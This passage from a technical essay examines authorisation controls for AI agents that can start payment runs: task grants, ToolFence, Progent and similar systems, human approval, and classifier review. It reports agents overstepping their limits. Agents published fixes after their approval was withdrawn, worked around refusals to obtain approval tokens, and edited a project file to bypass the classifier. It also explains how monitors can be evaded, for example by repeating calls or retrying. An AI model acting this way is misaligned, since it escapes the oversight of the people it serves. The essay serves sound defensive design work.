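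The check and the start also have to be atomic, meaning nothing can change between them. The payment service can do both in one database transaction. If a separate service holds the approvals, it can issue a short-lived reservation for one exact run, which the payment service uses up as it starts the run.

In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, agents published bug fixes to a live system after their approval had been withdrawn. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 fixes, while one that checked the approval at publication accepted none and added less than a millisecond of delay on average. By contrast, Rashidi cites a study in which rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools together reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%. The final check is therefore most reliable in the service that carries out the action, though it still covers only the facts included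 in the policy.

Withdrawing approval does little once the payment file has reached the bank. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. If the reply gets lost, the agent may change its plan instead of repeating the request, perhaps splitting the payment run into two smaller ones. Duplicate detection that relies on an unchanged request identifier would miss this. Until the payment service has confirmed the outcome of the first run, it should treat those invoices as possibly paid and refuse any new run that includes them.

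### Ways of refusing

The agent usually continues after a refusal, so the payment service's reply can influence the model's next step. No study has compared the main options on payment workflows, but related experiments give some indication of their effects.

If the payment service silently drops the request, the assistant may try again, or assume that the run started and tell the officer that her supplier will be paid tomorrow. Hiding the tool avoids this confusion. In Uppala's test with requests beyond the agent's permissions, Qwen 2.5 7B made no tool call in 86% of cases when the gateway hid the forbidden tools, compared with 35% when the prompt only listed the permitted ones. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 29% and 13%, so even with the forbidden tools hidden, it usually called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. Hiding the tool also leaves the company with fewer records of attempted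 starts, which it might want when reviewing the agent's role.

A denial with a reason lets the assistant explain the situation to the officer and may discourage it from looking for a way around, as Lim and Neo's results with a written rule suggest. But the agent can also learn from the reason how to get past the check. In Shi and Mou's experiments, the agent still obtained an approval token after the instruction to get one was removed, apparently because the refusal pointed to the missing authorisation. A refusal can also disclose information, which *Causality Laundering* (2026) calls denial-feedback leakage. If the payment service replies that a run exceeds the account balance, for instance, an agent with no access to the balance could work it out by trying different amounts. Naming the rule without the data behind it is safer.

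Converting the request into a proposal gives the agent something permitted to do next. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, after the protected service refused the agents' changes, the agents published to a separately authorised test system in 11 of 12 cases. Their instructions had named this alternative in advance, so the result may not apply to agents that first learn about proposals from an error message. The reply should state that no payment has been made, because an assistant could easily mistake a filed proposal for a completed run.

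A limit on repeated attempts stops an agent from working through every route it can find. The company should count all refused starts of the same workflow within one task, whichever tool the agent used, because agents vary their approach and a count of identical calls would miss some attempts. When the count reaches, say, three, the system should alert a member of staff. Further attempts in that task then fail automatically until the officer gives a new instruction, but the assistant can still answer her questions and work for other people. The limit also protects the decision point. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker could overload it by provoking many borderline requests.

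Termination ends the agent's loop, leaves the officer without an answer about invoice 4471, and may abandon other work halfway. That is too drastic for a single mistaken start, but reasonable if the assistant tries to change its own permissions or use a colleague's credentials. The company has to stop any subagents and remove queued requests at the same time, because a queued run can proceed without the assistant.

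## Limiting an agent to its task when its role allows more

If the assistant's role includes permission to start payment runs, even a well-enforced role check passes whether or not anybody asked for one. The officer's question about invoice 4471 exposed this gap.

Suppose a payments officer gives the assistant the October month-end procedure, which includes a payment run. The assistant correctly starts the run. An hour later she asks about invoice 4471, and the assistant starts a second run with the same permission. CheckAccess allows this run and would allow more. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, attribute this problem to a common rule in traditional access control, that the system grants a request whenever the requester has the permission. Under this rule, the system doesn't consider the task in progress or record how often anyone has used the permission.

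The officer could confirm every start, as in the delegated request described earlier. That works for a single payment run, but a month-end procedure may have dozens of steps, and confirming each one would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

### Why narrower roles don't close the gap

A company might first try making the role narrower, with a separate start permission for each combination of workflow, subsidiary and spending limit. With 12 workflows, 4 subsidiaries and 3 limits, that makes 144 permissions, and dividing suppliers into five groups raises the total to 720. The number of possible roles grows much faster, because n permissions can form 2ⁿ − 1 roles. Ten permissions can form 1,023. No company would need them all, but new kinds of task will often need a combination that no existing role has. Large organisations may already have hundreds or thousands of roles.

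Even then, the narrow roles wouldn't separate the two runs, because a role that lets the assistant start payment runs for one subsidiary, up to €500,000, covers both. To allow only the month-end run, an administrator would have to create a role for it, assign it to the assistant and remove it within the hour. Roles save work because job functions change slowly, and they lose this advantage when each role lasts for only one task.

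### Authority that ends with the task

A task grant gives an agent authority for one task. It is narrower than the agent's role and expires when the task ends. The idea is much older than language models. Thomas and Sandhu modelled it on signing a paper form. Any sales clerk may be allowed to sign sales orders, but when one clerk, Tom, signs order 1208, his signature permits certain actions on that order for a limited time.

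They call the electronic equivalent an authorisation step. When a step becomes valid, the system switches on the permissions that the step needs. Each permission has a usage count, and the system switches it off when the count reaches its limit. Someone can also put a step on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. In Thomas and Sandhu's notation, traditional access control information has the form

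P ⊆ S × O × A

where S is the set of subjects (the principals making requests), O the objects and A the actions. Task-based authorisation adds usage and validity counts, U, and authorisation steps, AS:

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

The traditional entry for the assistant is (assistant, payment run, start). The task-based entry is (assistant, payment run, start, one use, October month-end). Once the assistant has started the month-end run, no uses remain, so when it tries to start another after the officer's question, the attempt fails. If the officer notices a mistake before the run starts, she can put the step on hold while she corrects it.

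The company still needs roles, because whoever writes a task grant can make it too broad. Del Rosario and colleagues combine the two, with the role as the upper bound on what an agent may ever do and the tools for the current task as a narrower limit inside it. Let grant(g) be the permissions that task grant g still makes available. When agent a acts for user u, its authority is then

perms(s_a) ∩ perms(s_u) ∩ grant(g)

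No user is present for the finance director's Friday run, so the standing rule can issue a new single-use grant each week.

CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents, already lets developers limit an agent's tools for each task. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a financial agent with two tools, one for looking up market data and one for executing trades. A developer can give it only the lookup tool for a research task, and the task's list overrides the agent's own list. But if the developer leaves the task's list undefined, the agent gets all its tools. When they wrote their guide in 2025, CrewAI did not also limit tools by role, so forgetting the task's list removed the only restriction. If a grant is missing, the agent should have no authority to start anything.

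Somebody also has to write each grant. Staff can write one for the month-end procedure and reuse it every month, but they can't write one for every question a clerk might type. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to write the grant.

### How ToolFence derives and checks a grant

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine a model that interprets the request with an ordinary program that checks each tool call. Their main concern is prompt injection, particularly attacks that keep the expected tool but change an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. Applied to the officer's instruction to start today's payment run, the system works like this:

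1. A separate language model reads her authenticated request and a reviewed list of tools. It sees no invoices, emails or tool results, so text planted there can't influence it. It writes a set of capabilities, each of which permits one kind of call. Here they would include reading the due invoices and starting one payment run.
2. The controlling program replaces the model's labels for each tool's effect, such as "read" or "financial", with those on the reviewed list. The model therefore can't pass off a payment as a harmless lookup.
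3. Each capability specifies where its arguments may come from. A sensitive value, such as the date of the run, must match the request or a trusted record exactly. Other values must come from a named field in the output of a named tool, used in the same session. The agent may choose freely only where the value carries no authority.
4. When the assistant proposes a call, the program checks it without using a language model. It compares the tool, the effect and the arguments with the capability, and checks that the task has reached the right stage and that the capability has uses left.
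5. If everything matches, the program reserves one use in the same indivisible step as the check, then lets the call run. A confirmed success spends the use, and a confirmed failure returns it. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved.
6. If the grant lacks a capability that the agent needs, a separate reviewer decides whether to add it. The reviewer is another language model in the experiments. If it agrees, the agent has to propose the call again, and the program repeats its checks.

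Li and colleagues represent the state of the task as a guarded coloured Petri net, a formal model in which tokens carrying data move between places when a condition holds. In simplified form, a proposed call c may use capability γ only if

StageOK(γ) ∧ ToolEffectOK(c, γ) ∧ BindOK(c, γ) ∧ uses(γ) > 0

Tool results enter the net as evidence. They can supply a value that a capability requires, but they can't create a capability.

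When a user asks "why is invoice 4471 unpaid?", the model in step 1 should permit only reading. The assistant's attempt to start a run would then go to the reviewer in step 6. The design lets the surrounding software supply the reviewer, so a company could have an employee review financial actions.

The researchers collected 285 unauthorised proposals and 227 legitimate ones, then added the limits one at a time to see how much each contributed.

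| What the check covers | Unauthorised proposals allowed, out of 285 |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 254 |
| Tool and source of the arguments | 231 |
| Tool, source and workflow stage | 118 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 |

The check allowed every legitimate proposal at all four levels. The first row, which is close to what a role does, blocked only about one proposal in nine. The size of the later drops depends partly on the mix of cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately added proposals at the wrong stage and repeats of calls that had already reached their limit. The last row applies to the month-end example, where the second payment run repeats a start that was allowed only once.

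All five remaining failures came from one task in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as belonging to a new landlord. Checking where a value came from can't help when the user has been tricked into supplying it.

ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent running Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in tool results. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, and the agent took 1.63 times as long in a sample of 200 cases. On AgentLAB, a much harder benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps and several records, ToolFence reduced the success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. The researchers say the reviewer sometimes approves overly broad permissions when an attacker makes a harmful action look like a necessary step.

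### Progent, ActGov and PolicyGuide

The main alternatives differ in who writes the policy and in what they compare each action with.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool names and arguments against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then compares the old and new rules. Changes that permit less take effect automatically, while a person or a program has to approve any that permit more. For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. One of the tasks is to send a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the Slack tool, and this change needs approval. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the model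 can limit messages to that recipient without approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hand-written Progent rules are easy to get wrong and that hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen them. The approval step prevents this loosening only if the approver notices the bad change, and one Progent setting approves every expansion of permissions automatically.

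*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets most of the policy before the agent is deployed. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks and earlier attacks. A solver searches for cases where the rules would break a stated safety requirement, and administrators review the result before it is frozen. At run time, the system reduces each call to a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool, whether an argument came from an untrusted source and whether a required approval is outstanding. A language model supplies the facts that need interpretation, and an ordinary program applies the rules to them.

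*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares the agent's behaviour with the company's procedure. A language model turns the written policy into a graph of required steps, which the researchers check by hand. Each time the user writes, a second model identifies the step the conversation has reached and alerts the agent to anything missing. For a payment run, the graph could require an officer's request, a check of the total and the officer's confirmation, in that order.

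The table gives results for all four systems, as percentages without and then with each system.

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 64.3 |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1 → 0.0 | 87.8 → 75.5 |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6 → 0.7 | 76.7 → 60.0 |
| Progent | AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1 → 0.8 | 87.8 → 81.6 |
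| Progent | AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6 → 1.4 | 76.7 → 21.7 |
| PolicyGuide | τ²-bench airline, GPT 5.4 | 20.0 → 8.7 | 46.0 → 62.0 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, tasks and attacks differ. AgentDyn has longer tasks than AgentDojo, and its agents often have to follow legitimate instructions that they find while working. The figures for Progent come from Zhang and colleagues, who built the competing system. Progent's developers report a larger reduction in successful attacks on AgentDojo, from 39.9% to 1.0%, and say that it kept the agent useful.

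ActGov also had an advantage in this comparison because its makers developed its rules on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, fewer than with Progent. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A company adopting ActGov would probably have to develop rules on its own workflows first and repeat some of that work whenever the workflows changed.

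PolicyGuide is the only one of the four that increased useful work in these tests. Its figures for ordinary tasks count a task only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The gain was largest in telecom support, from 19.3% to 61.4%, where the policy consists mostly of ordered troubleshooting steps. The agent both followed the procedure correctly and reached the right outcome in 56.2% of telecom attempts, up from 17.5%. The improvement in retail wasn't statistically significant. The attack figures come from 20 airline tasks in which a simulated user makes false claims to obtain a forbidden change.

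However, PolicyGuide's enforcement is only advisory. The software intercepts the first unauthorised change after each message from the user, sends the agent a correction, and then lets further calls through until the user writes again. An agent can therefore get past it by ignoring the correction and repeating the call. Kang and colleagues say PolicyGuide shouldn't be the only control on high-stakes actions. A company could use it to help the assistant follow the month-end procedure, but the payment service would still have to refuse the start.

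These benchmarks test attacks from planted text or manipulative users, so they don't measure how often an agent starts a payment run because it misread a question. Some of the protection should still extend to overeager agents, because an ordinary program refuses any call without a matching capability, whatever caused the call. How much protection they get depends on whether the models that write and extend the grants also misread the question.

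### Different plans for the same goal

A grant can be broader than the task requires even if every call passes the check against it. Suppose the clerk asks when the company will pay invoice 4471. The assistant could read the invoice's approval date and the payment schedule, or it could build a draft payment file for Friday and look for the invoice there. Both plans answer the question, but the draft file contains the bank details of every supplier in the run. If the model that writes the grant generates only the second plan, the grant will include permission to build payment files, and every later check will pass.

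Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to consider permissions while it chooses a plan. For a goal g, let Π_q(g) be the candidate plans that meet a required standard of quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

The agent's plan has to be good enough and stay within the permissions already granted. Without the quality condition, minimising access would favour a plan that does nothing, since it needs no permissions. If several plans meet both conditions, the agent should weigh how much access and disclosure each requires, along with its cost and the effort it requires from the user. If none does, the agent can request a specific extension of its permissions, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify.

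Zhou and Zhang contrast two research systems that apply this reasoning at different points. MiniScope selects permissions for a plan the agent has already proposed, while Prudentia uses policies and data labels to guide the plan as it forms. Prudentia's approach suits the clerk's question better, because trimming permissions from the draft-file plan wouldn't lead the assistant to the simpler plan. It isn't always so easy to tell which plan is preferable. If one plan reads sensitive records inside the company and another sends less sensitive ones to an outside service, the choice depends on the company's policy.

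### Limits shared between agents

Grants can also fail when several agents work on one task. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items.

A payment run has the same problem. If the orchestrator gives two subagents a grant to start one run each, every check passes and the company may pay its suppliers twice. Individual limits of one use guarantee only that n agents will start at most n runs. The limit has to apply to the whole task. If L is the number of starts that the officer authorised, uᵢ the number that agent i has used and hᵢ the number it has reserved, the payment service should ensure that

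Σ (uᵢ + hᵢ) ≤ L

The service has to check how many starts remain in the budget and reserve one in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents could both see one remaining start and take it. Reserved starts have to count against the budget because a request may have succeeded even if its reply never arrived. ToolFence keeps each use reserved until its outcome is known, and it can share one budget among several agents.

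A simpler method is to divide the limit in advance. The orchestrator can give the only permitted start to one subagent, so the two don't need a shared record while they work. But if that subagent fails before using the start, the other can't take over until somebody reassigns the start. A spending cap for the task also has to be either shared or split, because two agents that may each pay up to €50,000 can together pay €100,000.

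### Objections to task grants

A model that writes a grant can misinterpret the request. Like the agent, it might take the officer's question about invoice 4471 as a request to pay it, and include permission to start a run. Using a separate model to write the grant doesn't rule this out, since different models can make the same mistake. ActGov's solver might not catch it either, because it checks the rules against stated safety requirements, not against what the officer wanted.

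The role limits the damage a mistaken grant can do. If the clerk's assistant has only the proposer role, the grant can't let it start anything. For agents with the start permission, the company can let the model write grants for reading and preparing work, but accept permission to start a payment run only from a standing rule, a procedure staff have already approved, or the officer's own confirmation. This reduces automation only for the few actions where a misreading would be expensive.

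Tight grants can also prevent legitimate work, as Progent's result on AgentDyn suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, *CaMeL*, an earlier defence that plans from the user's request and keeps untrusted data away from the planner, completed none of the ordinary AgentDyn tasks with any of four models. When Li and colleagues switched off ToolFence's ability to extend a grant in an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. The attack rate barely changed.

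Allowing extensions to an agent's permissions therefore seems worth the risk for most tools, as long as the agent can't approve them itself. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the extra work may be modest, though AgentDyn's less predictable tasks would presumably need more approvals. An extension that adds a financial action should get stricter review than one that adds a lookup, given how often AgentLAB's attacks still succeeded.

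An agent may also need access before anyone knows what the task requires. Nobody could have listed the tools needed for Alice's email without opening it. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the work in stages. The agent first gets limited access to explore, then looks for an adequate plan within the access it has been granted, and asks separately for any more it needs.

Exploration carries some risk, because reading can disclose information and expose the agent to planted instructions. ToolFence lets a local lookup through without review only if the lookup has no side effects, ToolFence has reviewed that kind of lookup before, and every argument comes from the user's request. A lookup that uses an address the agent found on a web page therefore still needs review.

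Payment runs suit this staged approach because the assistant can learn nearly everything it needs by reading. To answer the question about invoice 4471, it can look up the approval date and the payment schedule. If a run still seems necessary, the assistant can propose it to the officer without receiving permission to start it.

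## Approval by people and by classifiers

An assistant that can't start a payment run can still propose one, and somebody then has to decide whether to allow it. Even if a rule lets the assistant start runs for payments officers, the rule doesn't settle whether an officer's instruction to "make sure invoice 4471 goes out today" covers a run that also pays 300 other suppliers. The company can ask the officer, or have a second language model judge whether her words authorised the run. A model used this way is a classifier, because it sorts each proposed action into "allow" or "block" before the action runs.

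Both people and classifiers can let through an action that nobody authorised (a miss) or stop one that somebody did authorise (a false block).

### How people answer approval requests

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which commonly ask for approval before running a command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

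Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. It can affect people who are careful in other ways. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

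Some requests would be hard for even an attentive reader to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

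*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, and argues that a system that asks for approval 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. If the officer has approved every proposed run for a month, the company shouldn't conclude that the assistant can stop asking.

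People can approve an overreaching action even when a model has correctly flagged it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching actions, but approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask", which returned the decision to them. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

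Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In every group that was asked, more than 80% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. An action is authorised if somebody with the authority to approve it does so, even if she hadn't thought of it herself. The danger with payments is that an officer will approve a request without reading it.

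### Testers and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier answer most of the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user. In August, Anthropic made it the default on several plans and published a comparison with human review. For the comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

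The table combines the published counts for the testers and the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

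The result is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a long stream of requests. It is weaker evidence of how an officer would handle payment runs. The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and real users may be more careful. Yan's participants did much better with 18 requests in plain language, although the people and tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to any one cause. Anthropic also gives no rate of false blocks for this experiment, and it was testing its own product.

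Most importantly, the commands were visibly dangerous, whereas a payment run looks the same whether or not the officer asked for it. Recognising an unwanted run therefore requires noticing that the officer did not consent to it.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so some of the difference may come from the users or their work.

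### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic describes the process that a proposed action goes through:

1. File reads and edits inside the project go through at once, as do actions that the user's own rules allow. But auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Other actions go to the classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations can't talk it into a bad decision.
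3. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If that answer is "block", a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

Anthropic found that the user's messages were essential to the classifier. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

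Anthropic tested the stages on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real overeager actions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage only reviews actions that the first has blocked, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Here it cut false blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, while misses of overeager actions more than doubled.

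The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its Codex agent, and the figures for it also come from the developer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Because those cases were partly invented, the result can't be ranked against Anthropic's.

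### A vague request taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the change's recorded history. The classifier identifies the overwriting as risky but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

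A classifier could make the same mistake with payments. If the officer says "sort out invoice 4471", it could recognise that a run moves €412,600 and still take "sort out" as consent to the run. It could also treat Monday's instruction as covering Tuesday's run. The question "why is invoice 4471 unpaid?" should be easier to classify because it doesn't request any action, but nobody has measured how often a classifier gets such cases right in a payment system.

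A classifier can also wrongly approve an action when clear consent comes from the wrong person. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tested auto mode by making an agent propose particular tool calls. When the user's own input contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call tested. That is reasonable for a developer working on her own project. But if a clerk tells the assistant to start today's payment run, a classifier that checks only for a request would approve it, whether or not the clerk is allowed to make that request. The role check has to determine whether the clerk is allowed to.

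### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many targets it could include and how risky the setting is. In one prompt, the user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly named jobs outside the request. Each prompt has a fixed list of targets the agent may touch.

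The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorised.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed anyway | Miss rate | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

Part of the high miss rate comes from actions that auto mode doesn't check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that recorded them. Auto mode allows such edits because developers can review them later, but in these cases the file controlled the outcome.

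The remaining misses reflect a much harder test than Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, while Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work. Without tool results, the classifier may also lack the information to identify who owns a job with a similar name. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broad, though the mix of jobs explains some of that difference.

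Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't directly comparable with the 17%, and a company can't work out its own miss rate from either. Their study used invented environments, one agent model and one run per prompt. Another model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The results date from April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project. Its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

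More information about a command's effects does seem to help classifiers. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated workspace, shows the effects to a classifier, and then keeps or reverses them. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, Caper had a harmful outcome rate of 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. One of the six systems was auto mode, which the researchers ran with a substitute model as its classifier, so its score may not match the deployed product's.

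No one can test a bank transfer by making it and then reversing it. But the payment service can build a draft payment file without sending it, and show the suppliers, bank accounts and total to the officer or classifier who decides whether to approve it.

### Fixed rules and judged consent

A role check gives identical requests the same answer, so it can't distinguish Monday's instruction from Tuesday's question. A classifier can tell them apart because it reads what the officer wrote, but it will get some cases wrong and may answer the same case differently each time. When Jing and colleagues repeated their tests with identical evidence, the number of forbidden requests that Qwen3.5-9B allowed varied between runs. Even with the most reliable answer format, it reached six out of 80. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and don't expect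 such systems to provide firm guarantees.

Errors matter more when an agent tries again. If a classifier misses a fraction p of unauthorised actions, and its errors on k attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.17 and three attempts, the classifier has a 43% chance of approving at least one. The chance is probably lower when the attempts are similar, because the classifier will tend to repeat its answer. Repeating an attempt does not improve its chance of passing a role check.

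Adding a second classifier can make approval too strict. Jing and colleagues combined two models so that either could veto a request. The second model blocked the only request that the first had wrongly approved, but it also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

A classifier is better used within the limits of a role. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer answers requests that would otherwise go to a person, without widening what the agent may do by default. A classifier's approval likewise shouldn't extend the assistant's role.

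The agent also mustn't choose its own reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project can't switch auto mode on, which matters because agents can often edit project files.

### Which starts suit which check

Whether a person or a classifier should give approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how often the question comes up, and whether answering it requires working out what somebody meant. For its workflows, the company might sensibly divide approvals between the two as follows.

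| Start | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A payment run by an agent without the start permission | Fixed rule, which refuses | Nothing in the conversation could make it allowed |
| Friday's scheduled payment run | Fixed rule, which checks the schedule's record | The finance director has already decided |
| A comparison of supplier statements after a vague request | Classifier | The answer depends on her words, and a mistake wastes only computing time |
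| Today's payment run at an officer's request | The officer, who confirms the exact run | The money is hard to recover, and the request is rare |
| A new schedule for payment runs | The finance director | One yes leads to many runs |

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three Anthropic customers that already divide decisions in roughly this way. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands and leave routine work to the classifier. An engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These are marketing accounts, so they show what some users do but not how well it works.

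Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People caught little in the experiment, but an officer who confirms one run a day, with the suppliers and total in front of her, is much better placed to notice a problem than a tester facing a fiftieth command. She would lose that advantage if the company also asked her to approve every invoice lookup.

The company can use Anthropic's method to check whether the approver is still reading the requests. Every few weeks, the payment service could show her a payment run that nobody requested and that the service will never carry out. If she confirms it, the company needs to send her fewer requests or make them easier to read.

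## Prevention compared with detection after the fact

Role rules, confirmations and classifiers will let some unwanted payment runs through and delay some legitimate work. The company could instead let its agents start runs freely and correct the mistakes afterwards.

Security engineers distinguish controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an unwanted action before it takes effect, as when the payment service refuses to start a payment run. A detective control finds an action that has already happened, for example by comparing the day's payment runs with the officers' confirmations every evening. Detection alone only reveals the loss, so a corrective control is needed to limit or reverse it, for example by asking the bank to recall the payments.

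The usefulness of detection depends heavily on timing. If the assistant starts an unwanted run at 14:00 and the payment file goes to the bank at 16:00, an employee who notices at 15:00 can cancel the run before any money is sent, but one who notices the next morning has to ask 301 suppliers for the money back.

### Which policies a check can enforce

Some policies cannot be enforced by any preventive check. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has information about the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, but not about later steps or what the program would have done with different data.

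Let Γ be the set of executions (sequences of steps) that a policy allows, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of an execution σ. The mechanism can enforce the policy only if, for every σ outside Γ,

there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

Computer scientists call a policy a safety property if every violation becomes certain at a particular step and nothing that happens later can correct the violation.

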